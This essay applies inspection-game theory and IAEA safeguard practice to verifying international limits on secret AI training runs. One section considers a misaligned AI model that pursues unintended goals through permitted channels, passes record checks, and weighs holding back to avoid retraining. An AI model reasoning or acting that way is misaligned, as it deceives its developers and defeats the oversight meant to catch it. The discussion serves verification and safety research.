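For some kinds of cheating, anyone can look up the gain and the penalty. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, calculates how often a city should check tickets on public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so on average they no longer gain by cheating once the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check more than one trip in 20. Avenhaus says that Munich's figures came close to this rule, although regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. A government considering a secret training run cannot look up the gain or the penalty, and neither can the verifier trying to deter it.

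### The objection

Nobody knows beforehand exactly what a larger model will be able to do. Its value to a government also depends on how far rivals have got, because the same model might be decisive for a state that is ahead and nearly worthless to one whose rival already has a better model. A government will also value a secret training run less if it takes seriously the possibility, which Baker and colleagues mention, of an uncontrolled AI system causing global damage.

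The penalty depends on what other governments would do after an accusation. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and governments can use doubts about attribution as an excuse to wait. The penalty may shrink as the gain grows, since a state whose secret model gave it a decisive military lead might be too strong to punish.

Each side also has reason to mislead the other. A state that wants light inspection will claim to have little use for a bigger model, while its rivals will try to sound more determined to punish than they are. An estimate that was right when the parties signed could be wrong a year later, after an election or an advance in algorithms.

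Suppose a decisive lead would be worth eight times what full sanctions would cost the cheater. Analysts put the chance that a secret run produces such a lead at 1% to 20%, and the chance that sanctions follow detection at 10% to 80%. The ratio of expected gain to expected penalty is then between 0.1 and 16. If a caught cheater forfeits the gain, the detection probability needed to deter it is between 9% and 94%. If it keeps the gain, even certain detection would not deter it over most of the ratio's range.

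The objection that gain and penalty can't be reliably estimated comes mainly from arms-control theory. In *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control*, Beaumont, Evans and colleagues say the main limitation of game theory in their field is that modellers must assign payoffs to events and can rarely justify them. Writers on AI verification make parts of the same argument, but as reasons for verification. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, and Cankaya wants stronger verification where covert evasion could bring a strategic advantage.

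### An adversary that doesn't mind being caught

Deterrence also requires the cheater to have something to lose. A commenter on Cankaya's LessWrong post pointed out that both parties in his threat model are groups of people, which leaves out the case where the prover complies but its AI system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a system could secretly pursue those goals through permitted channels. Its traffic would match the hashes and pass replay, because the records would accurately show what it computed. The commenter added that deterrence assumes an adversary that cares what happens if it gets caught, and a misaligned model may not.

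This means that L could be zero in the deterrence formula. A model with nothing to lose would then gain on average by trying unless detection were certain, even if detection took away whatever it had won. It might hold back if a failed attempt would ruin a better opportunity later, for example because its developers would retrain it. But that depends on whether the model expects a later opportunity, which is at least as hard to estimate as a government's ambitions.

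Threatening the state that runs the model would give that state a reason to control it, but wouldn't deter the model. The commenter asked whether Cankaya's system was meant to cover this case or leave it to another layer of protection. Another layer seems better, because replay can establish which model ran, but deciding whether that model is safe to run requires testing it. Inspector agents reading sampled records might notice some scheming, but without deterrence, the verifier would have to sample enough records to stop it in time.

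### What inspection games settle without the payoffs

Game theorists have worked on inspection since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious studies. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee is keeping to an obligation that it may want to violate. The inspectee chooses its violation strategically, and the inspector looks for a scheme that ideally makes obeying the better choice for the inspectee.

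In Avenhaus's basic model for arms control, a state gets nothing extra if it obeys, keeps its gain if it cheats undetected, and suffers the penalty if the inspector detects the violation. This gives the usual deterrence condition for a cheater who forfeits the gain when caught, so applying the theory still requires knowing the ratio of gain to penalty.

But a verifier can often work out how best to use a fixed number of checks without knowing the payoffs. Once a state has decided to cheat in a particular way, it wants the lowest possible chance of detection and the verifier wants the highest, whatever the violation is worth. In the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Akira Okada writes that the best strategies in such games depend only on technical parameters, such as detection probabilities. To study whether inspections will deter the violation, he says,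 the modeller has to introduce "political parameters" that describe what each side wants.

In one of Avenhaus's examples, the inspector can find the best date for an inspection without knowing the state's gain or the penalty. A thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any violation, and the inspector can add one inspection during the year. A state that cheats gains steadily until it is detected, then keeps what it has gained but faces a fixed penalty. If inspections never make mistakes, the best date for the extra inspection is halfway through the year. An earlier date would leave too much time to cheat afterwards, and a later one would let a violation that began in January run too long. If the extra inspection misses 20% of violations, the best date is about 44% of the way through the year.

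Whether the inspection deters cheating does depend on them. With no extra inspection, the penalty has to exceed a full year's gain. An error-free inspection at midyear halves that. If the state can't observe when the extra inspection takes place, and the inspector picks the time at random in the best way, the penalty needs to exceed only about 37% of a year's gain. (The paper prints this last condition the wrong way round, but its payoff formula gives the direction used here.)

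With one observable inspection, there may be a range of dates that deter violations, which the game theorist Marc Kilgour called the cone of deterrence. If the penalty equals 60% of a year's gain, any date between 40% and 60% of the way through the year deters them. When such a range exists, it includes the midpoint of the year. An inspector who doesn't know the penalty can therefore choose the midpoint and get as much deterrence as a single observable inspection can provide, but won't know whether that is enough.

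The analysis is more complicated when the state can cheat several times. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) considers an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods. The state can count the visits. Each successful violation brings a reward, and the rewards may differ. For example, the last in a series of thefts of nuclear material may be worth the most because it completes a bomb. The inspector can detect a violation only by visiting while it is happening, and the game ends once a violation is detected.

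Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on how many violations the state intends or on what each is worth. This helps an inspector who finds nothing in March and doesn't know whether the state cheated in February, because the best plan for the rest of the year is the same either way.

The plan depends on the penalty, which von Stengel sets at a fixed multiple of the reward for the violation the inspector catches. The table shows what his formulas give for three visits in 12 months, against a state that intends one violation.

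| Penalty, as a multiple of the reward | Chance of a visit in the first month | State's average gain, as a share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 22% | 55% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |

When the penalty is heavy, the inspector saves visits for later, because the threat of a visit deters the state only while visits remain. The state's average gain from cheating never falls quite to zero, because once the state sees the last visit used, it can cheat safely for the rest of the year. An AI agreement with a fixed annual number of on-site inspections would have the same weakness. A verifier that draws a new random sample every month avoids this weakness because there is no quota to use up.

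The best plan in von Stengel's formulas is independent of the rewards only when the penalty rises in proportion to the reward. If the gain doubled and the penalty stayed the same, the penalty would be half as large a multiple of the gain, and the best plan would change. An inspector using the formulas therefore doesn't need to know the gain itself, but does need to know its ratio to the penalty.

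The relative gains also matter when there are several ways to cheat. Avenhaus reports that inspectors must put more effort into the categories where violations are more profitable. A verifier sampling from a register of identical chips can give each the same chance of selection without estimating what a forbidden run is worth. But to divide a budget between checking those chips and searching for secret data centres, it needs some idea of which route would give the cheater more.

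False alarms make the verifier's own payoffs relevant too. If a state always obeyed, every alarm would be false, and a verifier that could choose whether to inspect would choose not to. But if it stopped inspecting, the state would cheat. In Avenhaus's model, the two sides therefore settle into a pattern in which the state sometimes cheats, even when it would expect to lose by cheating if inspected. Suppose inspections catch 90% of violations and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and catching a violation rather than missing it benefits the verifier ten times as much as a false alarm harms it. The state then cheats about 0.6% of the time.

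The verifier can avoid this by credibly committing to inspect. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection Games* (1995). The inspector announces a strategy and binds itself to it, and the inspected state then responds. A treaty that fixes the sampling rate would bind the verifier in this way for AI training. In their model, leadership gets the state to obey, but the inspector has to announce a false-alarm rate that makes cheating no better for the state than obeying. To calculate that rate, the inspector needs to know the state's gain from cheating, its penalty if caught and its loss from a false alarm.

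### How nuclear inspectors set their goals

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to set inspection rates without knowing what a bomb is worth to each state. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that deterrence should increase with the agency's ability to detect violations. The IAEA therefore sets its goals in terms of nuclear material and time.

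The International Atomic Energy Agency measures nuclear material in significant quantities. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It includes unavoidable losses in manufacturing, so it isn't the same as a critical mass. The agency measures time by conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else.

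| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure, unirradiated compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantity goal at each facility is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more during an accounting period. The timeliness goal concerns abrupt diversion, in which a state takes that much in a single action. The agency also looks for protracted diversion, in which small diversions add up to a significant quantity.

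The agency may also set a performance target for each state, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. In the glossary's example for fresh fuel, checks are intensive enough to have a 50% chance of detecting gross defects. If the chance of catching the whole violation were also 50%, and a caught state lost its gain, the penalty would have to exceed the gain to deter the state. The agency doesn't make this calculation when it explains its goals. It works out the technically plausible routes to a bomb without judging whether the state intends to take any of them.

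The IAEA adjusts its effort to a state's record. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier glossary, which allowed longer detection times where the agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The adjustment relies on evidence of what the state has done, so the agency doesn't have to guess how much the state wants a bomb.

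### Setting a rate without the estimates

A verifier of AI training could likewise adopt a detection probability by convention, as Shavit does with his 90%. The parties could then negotiate over that number without either revealing what it would gain by cheating. Fixing the number in advance also helps commit the verifier. But any convention implicitly assumes how large the penalty is relative to the gain. It is hard to judge from nuclear experience whether a given percentage is high enough, because a state that stayed within the rules may have feared the inspectors or may never have wanted a bomb.

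Bounds are more informative, because a verifier that can't estimate the gain may still be able to rule out some values. In the earlier illustration, the ratio of gain to penalty was between 0.1 and 16. For Shavit's prover with 100,000 chips, and with forfeiture, deterring a run like Chinchilla-280B would take about 32 inspections a year at the low end and 949 at the high end. A verifier could plan for 949, which is less than 1% of the chips, so even a 160-fold uncertainty in the ratio is manageable. The objection is therefore much weaker for a violation of known size that the verifier can undo.

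Beaumont and colleagues have automated similar reasoning for a negotiation over how long a treaty should last and how many inspections it should allow. Two payoffs were too uncertain to fix, so they let each vary between 0.5 and 0.9 and used software to find the Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy) across the whole range. The software can identify options that are never part of an equilibrium in that range, and negotiators can discard them without knowing the exact payoffs.

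The verifier still has to estimate the bounds. Beaumont and colleagues chose theirs so that the model would give interesting results, and say that these bounds don't represent a real case. For a secret training run, most of the available evidence gives a lower bound on the gain, but the verifier needs an upper one. For example, a government that spends a billion dollars on a hidden data centre presumably expects to gain more than a billion. The value of a decisive military advantage has no obvious upper bound. If the cheater keeps the gain, a bound on the ratio is useful only if it is below 1.

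The approach closest to the IAEA's is to size the sample to the smallest violation that matters. The verifier decides how large a forbidden run it can tolerate and samples for anything larger. It then doesn't need to know the gain to decide what size of violation to plan for, but it must still choose a detection probability, by convention or from bounds.

A verifier must also know which violations matter. Baker and colleagues stress that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on the number of operations, doesn't establish that the rule addresses the danger. The comparison with nuclear material is strained here, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly if at all, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithmic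 progress may be rapid and that developers can split training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. They still expect that states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years of serious effort.

Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took 10²⁵, and the verifier would have to lower its threshold by a factor of eight. Even if the world's stock of chips didn't grow, the 131,000 inspections a year calculated earlier would rise to about a million. An agreement would therefore need a procedure for revising the threshold, and states would probably disagree about each revision. It would also need an equivalent of the rule on protracted diversion, so that a prover couldn't split a forbidden run into several permitted ones, each continuing from the weights of the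 one before.

Early detection goes furthest towards answering the objection, because it can reduce the gain instead of relying on an estimate of it. A half-trained model is usually worth much less than a finished one. If inspectors can find and halt a run before the model is useful, the cheater gets little for the money it spent, whether or not anyone imposes sanctions. This would work even if the finished model were worth more than any penalty, provided the cheater's chance of finishing it was small enough. Early detection is also the only one of these approaches that could help against a misaligned model, because it may stop such a model even if it doesn't deter it.

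A state that steals plutonium metal still needs an estimated seven to ten days to make the parts for a bomb, but a finished model needs no such conversion. The verifier therefore has to find a forbidden run while it is still training, and the number of inspections needed per year is inversely proportional to the time allowed for finding it. Shavit's 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a year-long forbidden run by its end. By the same formula, a 90% chance of catching it by the halfway point takes about 1,540 inspections a year, and a 90% chance within the first tenth takes about 7,700.

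Those numbers look manageable, but the verifier must also be able to act on what it finds. Somebody has to attribute the failed check, order the run to stop and make sure it has stopped, all within weeks. The prover must also be unable to resume from a hidden checkpoint on other chips. Finally, the gain has to come late in the run. If each month of training produced a useful model, the cheater would keep part of the gain however quickly the inspectors moved, and the verifier would again need to know how that part compared with the penalty. In Avenhaus's model the gain does build up over time, and even the best-timed extra inspection only reduces the penalty needed.

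### Penalties in the agreements of 2026

An agreement could at least reduce the uncertainty about L by stating a penalty. As of early October 2026, neither of the two most prominent new arrangements appears to state one.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. According to NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it might damage its reputation, or annoy a government that buys its products and could regulate it, but nobody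 could calculate a detection probability from that.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. The two governments have not yet announced a limit on training whose violation they could punish.

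The fines in the European Union's AI Act are more exact, but they apply to companies. Nuclear safeguards apply to states but set no fixed penalties, since governments decide case by case how to respond to a violation. A future agreement on AI training could list the export licences or shared computing that a violator would lose automatically. Its rivals would still have to agree that a violation had taken place, but they wouldn't have to agree on a punishment. A state that expected a decisive advantage from its secret model might still accept those losses.
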